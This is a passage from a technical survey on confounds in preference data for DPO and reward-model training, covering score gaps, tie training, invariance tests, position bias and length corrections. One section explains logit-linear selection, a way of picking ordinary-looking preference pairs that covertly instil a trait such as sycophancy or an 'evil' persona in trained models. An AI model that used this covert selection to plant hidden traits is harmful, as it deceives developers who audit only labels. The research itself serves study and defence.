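All three studies found that a high-scoring chosen response helps, but they disagree about how large the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses should be. In the study by He and colleagues, large gaps were harmful and small ones were nearly as good as moderate ones. Xiao and colleagues found that small gaps were much worse than moderate ones, and that large gaps were harmful only when the rejected response was the lowest scorer. Pan and colleagues found that wider gaps usually helped a little, but with prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, using a low-tier rejected response instead of a high-tier one reduced the win rate from 19.6% to 19.2%.

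The disagreement comes partly from what "large" means in each study. Pan et al. had five responses per prompt, so their worst response was the lowest of five rather than of 400. Xiao et al. also found no harm from rejecting responses that were merely poor. He et al. measured gaps in whole points on a judge's scale, across models of very different ability. A gap of 4 could therefore pair a good response from a strong model with a bad one from a weak model, and knowing which model wrote each response would then help to predict the label.

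The small-gap results are harder to reconcile. Xiao and colleagues' smallest gaps were between responses near the top of one model's range, where a reward model's rankings may mostly reflect noise or its own biases. A one-point gap between responses from two different models is probably more trustworthy.

The benchmark scores in these studies don't show how much of a spurious feature the trained models picked up. A length-corrected win rate adjusts the evaluation for length, but it doesn't stop the training pairs from rewarding length. The advice to use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one also has a drawback if the scorer is biased. In the example above, the highest-scoring of 200 responses is 1.23 standard deviations longer than one picked at random from the rest.

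### Pairs within one solution strategy

Another way to narrow the choice is to require both responses to use the same method. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) argue in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that pairing a well-executed poor strategy with a badly executed good one gives the model a confusing signal. The label doesn't show whether the strategy or the execution decided the outcome.

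They gave 450 mathematics problems to a model with eight different prompts, each asking for a different strategy, such as working backwards or calculating numerically. A judge scored each solution from 0 to 1. Training then had two stages:

1. **Choosing a strategy.** The best of the eight solutions is the chosen response in seven pairs, one with each of the others. This gives 3,150 pairs.
2. **Carrying it out.** The method pairs solutions that use the same strategy, mainly an original and a corrected version of it. This stage has 2,680 pairs.

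The accuracy of an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of problems rose from 64.2% to 66.1% after the first stage and to 69.8% after the second.

It isn't clear that pairing within strategies caused the second gain. Mohsin and colleagues report that 1,989 of the 2,680 pairs in the second stage, or 74%, consist of two original solutions. Each strategy produced only one original solution per problem, so two originals for the same problem must use different strategies. The most common combinations they list for this stage also pair different strategies, such as numerical with step-by-step. A proper test would compare within-strategy and cross-strategy pairs with the same score gap.

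The first stage is an extreme case of partner reuse. Its 3,150 pairs contain only 450 different chosen solutions, so accidental features of those solutions are less likely to average out. The sampling error in any feature's average on the chosen side is √7 (about 2.6) times what it would be with 3,150 different solutions.

Mohsin and colleagues defend this design by arguing that pairing two inferior strategies produces conflicting updates, because the second-best solution is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. These comparisons are consistent under the Bradley–Terry model, since rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the best, second-best and third-best solutions satisfy both. Pairs of inferior strategies may still use up training on rankings that the developer doesn't need.

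### Choosing pairs to plant a hidden trait

Selection can change what a dataset teaches even when every response and label stays the same. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced *logit-linear selection*, which picks pairs from an ordinary preference dataset so that a model trained on them behaves as if it had a particular system prompt. The prompt might be "You really love owls", and the selected pairs need not mention owls. The method has three steps:

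1. For every response, a teacher model computes how much the prompt s changes the response's log-probability: Δ(x, y) = log π(y|x, s) − log π(y|x).
2. Each pair gets a weight, which is Δ for the chosen response minus Δ for the rejected one, divided by their combined length.
3. The developer keeps the pairs with the highest weights and trains on them with DPO.

Each weight measures how much a pair's original label happens to agree with the hidden prompt. In the full dataset, agreements and disagreements may roughly cancel. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. Keeping only the pairs with positive weights raises the average weight to 0.8 standard deviations, and keeping the top 3.4% raises it to 2.2. In the log-linear model described earlier, the first training step is proportional to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, so selection alone can create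 a direction that the full dataset lacked.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) kept 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset. One subset was selected using a prompt describing an extremely sycophantic model, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily, and another using a prompt describing an evil model. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened each trait compared with DPO on a random subset. The effect also appeared in student models that differed from the teacher used to choose the pairs.

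Developers vary widely in how strictly they select pairs. In its owl experiments on existing datasets, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* keeps only the top 5% of positive-weight pairs from Stack Exchange but every positive-weight pair from the smaller OpenAssistant dataset.

The method doesn't work on every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied it to the size-ordered pairs in Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data for Olmo 3's chat models. Training on the 25,000 pairs with the highest weights for sycophancy raised sycophancy by less than 3% compared with training on a random 25,000. Removing those pairs didn't effectively reduce sycophancy either. This may be because pairs from the same two generators differ in much the same ways, which leaves less variation to select on.

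Logit-linear selection is designed to select for a trait. An ordinary filter is unlikely to correlate with a love of owls by accident, but it could easily correlate with length, tone or confidence. A minimum score gap, a distance limit and a rule that drops texts without partners all discard some pairs, and a developer who checks only the labels won't see which traits the discarded pairs had been balancing.

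## Telling a confound from a real difference in quality

Suppose a developer finds that the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, or use numbered steps more often. Either feature might be a confound, or it might be part of what makes the chosen responses better. If it is part of what makes them better, removing its influence will make the model worse.

### The invariance test

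Moya and colleagues make an assumption about spurious features that a developer can turn into a test. The developer changes one feature of a response, keeps everything else fixed, and asks whether the result is better, worse or equally good. If it is equally good, the feature is spurious for that prompt. Putting the answer to the tablet question in a bulleted list changes nothing the user needs, so layout is spurious there. Deleting the advice to ask the doctor makes the answer worse, so that advice is part of the answer's quality.

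Whether a difference between two responses is a confound or a real difference in quality depends on the standard the developer intends, which may differ from the taste of whoever ranked the responses. If a judge scores the bulleted version higher, that is evidence of the judge's preference, which may not match the developer's standard.

The labels don't provide a standard for telling a confound from a real difference in quality. If every complete answer in a dataset is also long, "prefer complete answers" and "prefer long answers" explain the labels equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data alone isn't enough to fully identify which features are spurious.

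### Four hard cases

Length is difficult to change by itself because extra words can add information. If a user asks for a detailed explanation, cutting it from 300 words to 100 makes it worse by removing content, but stretching a 100-word answer to 300 by repeating each point doesn't make it better. Word count alone therefore doesn't distinguish padding, which is a confound, from detail that improves the answer. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* separates the effects of length and content with two sets of pairs, one with similar content at different lengths and one with different content at similar lengths.

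Mathematics prompts often require the final answer to be marked, for example with a box, so that a program can find it. Omitting a required box makes the response worse, but a box around a restaurant's name in ordinary chat doesn't help the reader. Even when the box is required, a model can rank a pair without checking the arithmetic if only the chosen response has one. A developer who wants to teach arithmetic should therefore pair two boxed answers.

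Whether a hedge makes an answer better or worse depends on whether the fact is uncertain. "You probably need 30 tablets" is worse than "You need 30 tablets", because the number is certain. But whether the user can stop taking them early depends on the drug, so an answer to that question is worse without a hedge. Preference labels are a poor guide to which hedges belong. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which reward models scored otherwise identical responses higher when they stated more confidence, and in which human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

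Refusal can be right or wrong for requests that sound alike. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes 284 harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and 157 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. If a preference dataset contains only harmful requests, refusal predicts the chosen response every time. Held-out pairs from that dataset can't show whether a model trained on it has learned to favor refusing anything that sounds alarming.

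### Evidence that people sometimes want length

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a reward model stops relying on length. They trained Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human-labelled answers to open questions. One version used data balanced so that the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. Another, Odin, learned separate scores for length and quality and discarded the length score. Their own method kept both scores and adjusted the weight given to length according to the prompt.

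| Training | Accuracy on human labels | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when the chosen response is longer | Errors when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length score discarded (Odin) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Removing the influence of length lowered accuracy by three or four points and more than doubled the error rate on what Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive data. The second result is weaker than it sounds because their appendix defines a pair as length-sensitive if its chosen response is longer, regardless of what the prompt asked for. A model that stops favouring long text will almost inevitably make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the rest.

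The fall in overall accuracy isn't conclusive either, because the human labels reflect any bias the raters had towards long answers. The published error rates imply that raters chose the longer response in roughly 59% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer one would have been about as accurate as the two models that ignored length.

The last row is better evidence. If raters simply liked long text, they would like it on every prompt, so adjusting for the prompt should help little. Bu and colleagues also trained language models against these reward models and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The prompt-weighted version beat the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, although its answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). The balanced version won 25% and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before this training. That fits the leakage described earlier,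 which can make balanced data favour short answers.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This prevents padding from deciding the result, but it can't show whether a longer answer would have been worth the extra reading.

### Comparing features in the data

The easiest check, which needs no trained model, is to take the pairs in which only one response has a given feature and count how often that response is the chosen one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection. The response with a list was chosen 65.5% of the time, and the response with jargon 54.4%. For length, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite figures showing that the longer response is chosen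 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets.

The developer should repeat the count within each subject, because opposite patterns in mathematics and code can cancel out. Comparing responses to the same prompt is even better. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to a set of prompts, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt.

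Small samples can also mislead. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) first concluded from 500 pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data that rejected replies were longer on average. In the full test set of 8,552 pairs, people preferred the longer reply 52.9% of the time.

As the two-feature example showed, comparing averages doesn't prove that a feature is a confound or that it is harmless.

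### Predicting the label from surface features

A developer can next train a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as length, lists, bold text and answer markers, and test it on new pairs. If it identifies the chosen response in nearly every pair, as it did for one of the fixed generator pairs described earlier, a model could rank the data without judging content.

Moderate accuracy is harder to interpret. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a language model told to prefer the longer response matched about 57% of human labels in two large datasets. A similar figure for machine-made pairs would be unremarkable, but 80% would need an explanation.

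An accuracy near 50% rules out only the listed features as confounds, and only in combinations that the classifier can represent. Kirin tested whether a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a frozen language model's internal states, could tell which of two replies a person had preferred. The probe was right in 61.5% of pairs, while a baseline classifier that used only reply length and the overall size of the internal state vectors was right in 52.9%. The probe must therefore have used something more, but Kirin notes that the comparison doesn't measure how much it still relied on length.

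### Swapping the order

Any evaluator that reads two replies together needs testing in both orders. Kirin's project also had an evaluator of this kind, trained with the replies in random order. An earlier version of the paper tested it with the preferred reply always first and reported 95.2% accuracy. Kirin's rerun of that test gave 94.9%, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first.

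Let s(a, b) be the evaluator's score when reply a comes first, with a positive score meaning that it picks a. For chosen reply c and rejected reply r, the score splits into two parts:

content = ½ [ s(c, r) − s(r, c) ]

order = ½ [ s(c, r) + s(r, c) ]

The content part alone picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs. The order part was 1.5 times as large on average.

Kirin's check for order effects in the earlier version couldn't detect a constant preference for the first reply. Kirin swapped 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders, which seemed reassuring, but adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Randomizing the order isn't enough either, since it would have given an accuracy of 57.1%. The remedy is to score each pair in both orders and combine the results.

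This check finds only position bias. It is unnecessary for a reward model that scores one response at a time, or for the implicit reward margin of a model trained with DPO.

### Testing where the feature opposes quality

A model that relies on a feature should do badly when the worse response has more of it. Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests this with three versions of each response: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs. In the easy pairs, the right response is more detailed or more formatted. In the normal pairs, the styles match, and in the hard pairs, the wrong response is more detailed or more formatted.

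| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork pairs (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

A model unaffected by style would score about the same in all three columns, but both models fell below chance in the last one. *Patterning in Practice* reports that newer reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs are much less affected by style, so these figures don't describe the best current models.

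Developers can also look for such cases in their own data. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each suspected feature, it takes real examples that have the feature but not the label usually associated with it, and checks whether the classifier is unusually likely to give that label anyway. If so, the feature gets a more demanding test with rewritten text. Naturally occurring exceptions may be unusual in other ways, though. If a short answer beats a long one, for example, the prompt may be odd or the label wrong.

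A better score on the hard combinations doesn't prove that a model is better. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the Gemma model's training pairs, its hard score rose by 14.2 points, but its accuracy fell sharply on harmless requests that sound alarming. They traced the drop largely to a small class of training pairs.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct check is to apply the invariance test to both the intended standard and the trained model. A feature is a learned confound if changing it affects the model's score but not the quality of the response.

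Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. When the feature was flattery, language-model judges preferred the exaggerated version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%. Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, because people mostly liked the lists too. Without the human judgements, the models' strong preference for lists would have looked like a bias.

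Rewriting one feature usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* by changing whether film reviews begin with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. If we simply compared the two rewards, we would wrongly conclude that the opening vowel had lowered the reward by 2 points.

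They solve this by rewriting the rewrite to restore the vowel, then comparing the two rewritten versions. Neither version has typos and both score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the reward independently of the feature under test.

With this correction, length affected several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of averages suggested. Reber and colleagues argue that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This also matters for Liu and colleagues' benchmark, because its short responses are summaries of the long ones and may leave out content as well as words.

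*DynaCF* (2026) applies the idea to preference pairs. It removes surface features such as formatting and wordiness from the chosen response, leaves the rejected one alone, and records how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference flips. A developer could measure the same changes in the implicit reward margin after DPO. The method gives pairs with no valid rewrite a sensitivity of zero, so untested pairs look robust.

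Some features can be added to a response without rewriting it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a sycophantic opening to some test responses and measures how the reward model's accuracy changes. The opening should go on only one response in each pair, because if both had it, any fixed bonus the reward model gives it would cancel out when the scores are compared.

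All these checks use existing responses, but a trained language model writes its own. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model's sensitivity to a feature doesn't show how a language model trained on its scores will behave. The developer therefore also has to measure the feature in the trained language model's answers.

### When test pairs leak from training

Accuracy on held-out pairs is a valid check only if those pairs are new. Kirin's earlier probes failed to meet this condition in two ways, with opposite results.

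One probe was trained on the difference between the internal states for the chosen and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference and its negative, with opposite labels. Kirin had split the data by row, so the test set contained negatives of training rows, and the probe's design guaranteed that it would classify these correctly if it had fitted the originals. It scored 84.5% with this split, and 61.5% after Kirin split the data by pair and fixed a separate fault in how the software cut long texts.

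The other probe labelled single replies as chosen or rejected. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was the wrong one. It scored 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin had read this score as evidence that the model represented preference only as a comparison between replies. With a proper split, the probe scored 54.9%.

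Splitting the data by pair is enough when each text appears in only one pair. But many of the pairing rules described earlier reuse texts. For example, the best of eight solutions may be the chosen response in seven pairs. When texts are reused, all pairs that share a prompt or a response should go on the same side of the split.

Cutting long texts can hide a real difference in quality. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, and keeping only the first 384 tokens often removes that reply. In Kirin's data, this made 7.7% of the held-out pairs identical, and the scoring rule counted every one as an error. Keeping the end of the text instead, and giving half credit for exact ties, solved this.

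### Why high accuracy doesn't settle the question

Even on a clean split, high accuracy shows only that a model can predict labels from the same source. Any feature that predicts the label can raise accuracy, whether or not it is the target difference. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which an object's shape determines its label, but its colour matches the label in 98% of the training data. A classifier that could use both reached nearly 99% accuracy in training, then fell to about 14% when the relation between colour and label reversed. A classifier that could use only shape, the intended feature, scored about 85% both times.

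Very high accuracy can be a sign of a confound. If an ordering rule is right about 80% of the time, a model that ranks responses purely by quality will agree with about 80% of the rule's labels. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels in Geng and colleagues' best dataset. GPT-4o's verdicts are imperfect, so a model that ranked purely by quality could agree with somewhat more of the labels. But a model that matched 98% of them on new pairs would almost certainly be recognizing which generator wrote each response.

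## Reducing a confound with tied pairs and rewritten responses

Matching keeps a known confound from differing within pairs, but usually at the cost of discarding many of them. *Tie training* adds pairs instead. A tie is a pair whose two responses are equally good but differ in spurious features, and Moya and colleagues propose mixing ties into ordinary DPO data:

1. Find or write two equally good responses to a prompt that differ in features the model should ignore. For the tablet question, both might give 30 and advise asking the doctor, one in two plain sentences and the other as a bulleted list with an introduction.
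2. Toss a coin to decide which of the two to mark as chosen.
3. Add the pair to the ordinary pairs and train with the usual DPO loss.

Because a coin toss decides which version is marked as chosen, any preference between the two raises the average loss. If t is the implicit reward margin of the list over the plain version, the average loss over the two possible labels is −½ [log σ(t) + log σ(−t)]. This is 0.693 when t is 0, 0.813 when t is ±1, and 1.127 when t is ±2, so training pushes t towards zero. If the developer always marked the plain version as chosen, the tied pairs would teach the model to prefer plain text.

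### Why ties resist only the spurious weights

In the log-linear model described earlier, each pair's update is proportional to the difference between its two responses' features. In a tie, that difference is zero for every core feature, so ties never directly change the weight for correctness. Random labels make the differences in spurious features average to zero, so on average ties don't favor either direction. But the squares of those differences don't cancel, and they add to the second-moment matrix M, which determines how strongly training limits a weight's growth.

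Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. The equilibrium becomes

( α M + (1 − α) M_tie ) w = (2α/β) m

where every entry of M_tie that involves a core feature is zero. For correctness alone, mixing in ties scales both the push and the resistance by α, so the two changes cancel. For a spurious feature, the push shrinks to α times its old size while the ties add resistance.

Moya and colleagues derive a simple bound for the case where all spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, in both kinds of pair. If r is the ratio of a spurious feature's mean squared difference in ties to that in ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

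α / ( α + (1 − α) r )

With α at 0.75 and r at 5, the bound is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375.

| Share of ordinary pairs (α) | Bound when r = 1 | Bound when r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Tied pairs with a strong contrast are more useful than a larger number with a weak contrast. A dataset where a quarter of the pairs are strong-contrast ties does better than one where half are weak-contrast ties.

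In the earlier two-feature example, chosen responses were ahead by the same amount in correctness and length, and the model gave each a weight of 0.08. Adding ties with α at 0.75 and r at 5 lowers the weight on length to 0.025 and raises the weight on correctness to 0.108. When the developer had balanced average length, leakage gave length a weight of −0.08. The same ties shrink that weight to −0.025 and lower the weight on correctness from 0.16 to 0.132. In both cases, the weight on correctness moves towards 0.12, the value it would have if the model couldn't detect length. Ties therefore change what the model learns about quality, but only indirectly, and in this example the change is in the right direction.

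### The hotel and neural-network tests

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model that chooses between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determine which hotel is better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees are irrelevant, but they correlate with quality in the training pairs. For ties, the researchers used hotels of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in these five attributes.

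| Training | Same correlations as in training | Correlations suppressed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlations reversed and did not lower it when they stayed the same. The model still relied somewhat on the irrelevant attributes, since its accuracy fell by almost 10 points when they stopped carrying information. It did better with reversed correlations than with suppressed ones, possibly because a weak but consistent pull towards the worse hotel only narrows the better hotel's margin, while random variation in five attributes sometimes outweighs a small difference in quality.

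Moya and colleagues report an α of 0.3, which by their definition means that 70% of the training pairs were ties. They say they did not optimize this value.

They also repeated the small neural-network test described earlier. The network was more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted, and with α at 0.75, ties narrowed this gap from about 70 percentage points to 45. Accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to 70%. These two results can't both come from the same test pairs, because accuracy on the agreeing pairs would then be 115%. Ties made little difference when the training set was small, which fits the theory, because estimation error dominates there and ties reduce only the shift error.

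### Choosing which ties to train on

A tie teaches nothing if the model already treats its two responses as equal. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues show this from the gradient of a tie's loss, averaged over both labels:

(β/2) · tanh(t/2) · d

Here t is the tie's margin and d is the difference in spurious features. The gradient is zero when t is zero, and about 7.6 times as large at a margin of 2 as at a margin of 0.2. This suggests a cheap way of choosing ties:

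1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs only.
2. Compute its implicit reward margin on every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

A large margin doesn't guarantee that a tie helps. Training on a tie changes the spurious weights in a direction that also depends on the ordinary pairs, and some ties increase the model's overall reliance on spurious features. Moya and colleagues derive an exact first-order formula for each tie's effect, but using it requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. They prove that ranking by margin is the best available substitute, on average, if the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs.

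They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. The hotel task now had seven irrelevant fields. For the emoji task, they took real pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, always marked the safe one as chosen, and added one emoji a different number of times to each response. The safe response usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy without the emojis.

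| Task, correlations reversed | 500 ties picked at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Both columns include tie training, so the differences between them show only the benefit of selection. Training on 300 selected ties for hotels, or 500 for emojis, worked better than training on 750 random ones. The advantage necessarily narrowed as the selected set approached the whole pool. Even with selection, the model ranked almost a third of the emoji pairs wrongly, although the responses came from a dataset that pairs a safe response with an unsafe one.

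Selecting pairs by margin carries a risk that these tests couldn't reveal. In both tasks, a program changed only the irrelevant fields or the emojis, so the candidates were almost certainly real ties. If a language model rewrote the tablet answer and accidentally dropped the advice about the doctor, the two answers would no longer be tied, and a good model would correctly give them a large margin. Selecting the largest margins would then favor pairs like this one, and labeling them at random would train the model to be indifferent to the missing advice.

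### Knowing that two responses are equally good

Tie training requires judging whether two responses are equally good instead of which is better, and that judgment still has to come from somewhere. Moya and colleagues describe three situations. If the developer knows the spurious feature, they can change it directly. If they have only a list of suspects, such as wordiness and layout, they can rewrite responses along each one while keeping the content. If they have no suspects, they can build pairs across prompts, which can vary many features at once. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building ties automatically is an open problem.

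Treating two responses as tied when they differ slightly in quality does limited harm. If the mean squared quality difference in ties is one-fifth of that in ordinary pairs, and quality is uncorrelated with the spurious features, the formula above also gives the loss of weight on quality. 94% of that weight remains when α is 0.75, but only 68% when α is 0.3. The hotel ties were only nearly equal in quality, and accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall.

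Systematic mistakes in identifying ties are worse. Suppose the developer treats responses as tied when they get equal scores from the judge in the earlier example, whose score is quality plus half of length. If one of two tied responses is longer by one unit, it must be half a unit lower in quality. Random labels train the model to be indifferent between them, which it can achieve by giving length half as much weight as quality. The ties would then teach the bias they were supposed to remove. A developer therefore needs evidence of equality that doesn't come from that judge, such as knowing that the responses differ only by a program's edit that cannot affect the content.

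Random labels on tied pairs solve one problem with contrastive revision, which is that the rewriter's style predicts the label. In a tie, the rewritten version is chosen only half the time, which discourages the model from relying on that style too. But if the rewriter also corrects typos, the same labels train the model to ignore typos. Rewriting both versions, as Reber and colleagues do when measuring a feature's effect, should reduce this problem.

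### Reversing the labels of pairs that differ only in style

Some datasets already contain ties. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied how to teach a model facts from a set of documents. They continued its pretraining on synthetic text about the documents, then built preference pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long stories, a judge with access to the story found about two-thirds of the model's answers factually correct. In those pairs, DPO lowers the probability of a correct answer because its style differs from the reference answer's.

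Their method leaves the labels alone when the rejected answer is wrong and swaps them when it is right. If p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each swapped pair gets the weight

p / (1 − p)

When p is one-third, the weight is one-half. For every ordinary pair that pushes the model towards the reference answers' style, two swapped pairs each push it half as hard the other way, so the average push is zero at the start of training. The pushes cancel only if the difference in style is the same in every pair, which is plausible when all the reference answers follow one template and a single model wrote all the others.

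| Training after continued pretraining | Accuracy on QuALITY |
|---|---|
| None | 56.21% |
| DPO at its original learning rate | 52.77% |
| SamPO, a length-corrected form of DPO | 57.32% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

The trained rows show each run's best checkpoint. Tuning the learning rate and filtering out pairs with correct rejected answers never brought DPO more than 0.6 points above the untrained baseline. Over three random seeds, the new method averaged 58.55% with a standard deviation of 1.75, so its advantage is probably real but uncertain in size. The difference between the methods was much larger on AToKE, a benchmark about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. Accuracy was 0.885 before preference training, 0.738 after DPO and 0.982 after style-debiased DPO, but these results come from one seed.

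Swapping cancels the effect of a mean difference in style, while randomly labelling tied pairs only shrinks it. However, Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that swapping doesn't remove leakage, so the method relies on limited training to keep the model close to its starting point. They haven't compared swapping with random labels on the same pairs.

A wrong verdict also does more harm, because it trains the model towards a false answer. The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal. When the judge saw only the two answers and not the story, it marked about 11% of the model's answers as wrong instead of 33%. Swapping also taught the model not to stop writing, because every reference answer ended with the same template and training lowered the probability of most of these answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed this by leaving the end-of-text token out of the margin.

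### Neutral pairs, counterfactual rewrites and length terms

Cross-prompt ties had already appeared in RRM, a method for training reward models that Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025. RRM adds neutral pairs made from responses to other prompts. For example, a long guide to pruning roses and a short note on income tax are equally useless as answers to the tablet question, whatever their length or layout. RRM gives such pairs a soft label of one-half, which produces the same loss as averaging over both labels of a tie. The developer doesn't need to list the spurious features or judge whether two responses are equally good. But training on these pairs discourages a preference between two irrelevant answers, and a language model might still favour length when both answers are relevant.

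Counterfactual rewriting keeps the original prompt. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* applies it to length, using the two sets of pairs described earlier. CROME, published in 2026, has a language model list the attributes that make an answer good and uses them to create new training pairs. Lamparth and colleagues collected the results of all three methods in a survey of 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning. The length-corrected win rates below come from AlpacaEval.

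| Method | Model trained | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma 2 9B | 33.46% | 52.49% |
| Counterfactual length rewriting | OpenLLaMA-3B | 18.97% | 37.18% |
| CROME | Gemma 2 9B | 52.4% | 59.9% |

All three also made answers shorter. These tests are larger and more natural than the ones with hotels or emojis, but each used only one kind of model and none has an error range. Lamparth and colleagues also found signs of side effects. RRM's accuracy on reasoning pairs in RewardBench fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The length-rewriting study measured length-controlled accuracy only on pairs where people preferred the shorter response, so that measure couldn't show whether the correction had gone too far.

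Changing the loss is simpler because it requires no new pairs. R-DPO subtracts a fixed penalty for each token, SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, and SamPO computes the margin from equal numbers of randomly drawn tokens. These methods can correct only for length. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment, SamPO recovered 1.11 points of accuracy, while the method that targeted style as a whole recovered 2.96, which suggests that length was only part of the problem. SamPO also shortened the answers to two words, compared with about 200 words for the other method.

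The evidence for length penalties is mixed. In tests by R-DPO's developers on summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With the penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward across the trained model's own responses in 11 of 12 settings. C2PO, a 2026 variant of DPO, combines length normalization with a correction for stereotypes and other shortcuts. It improved scores on bias benchmarks without lowering scores on general ones, but those benchmarks measure classification accuracy, not how the model writes.

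### When correcting one feature moves the problem to another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one spurious feature from a reward can increase the pressure on others. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, using scores from a Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ × (number of tokens) / 100 from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models at each setting.

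They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where a model must write its own answer and give the probability that it is right. In the table, *discrimination* is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
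|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

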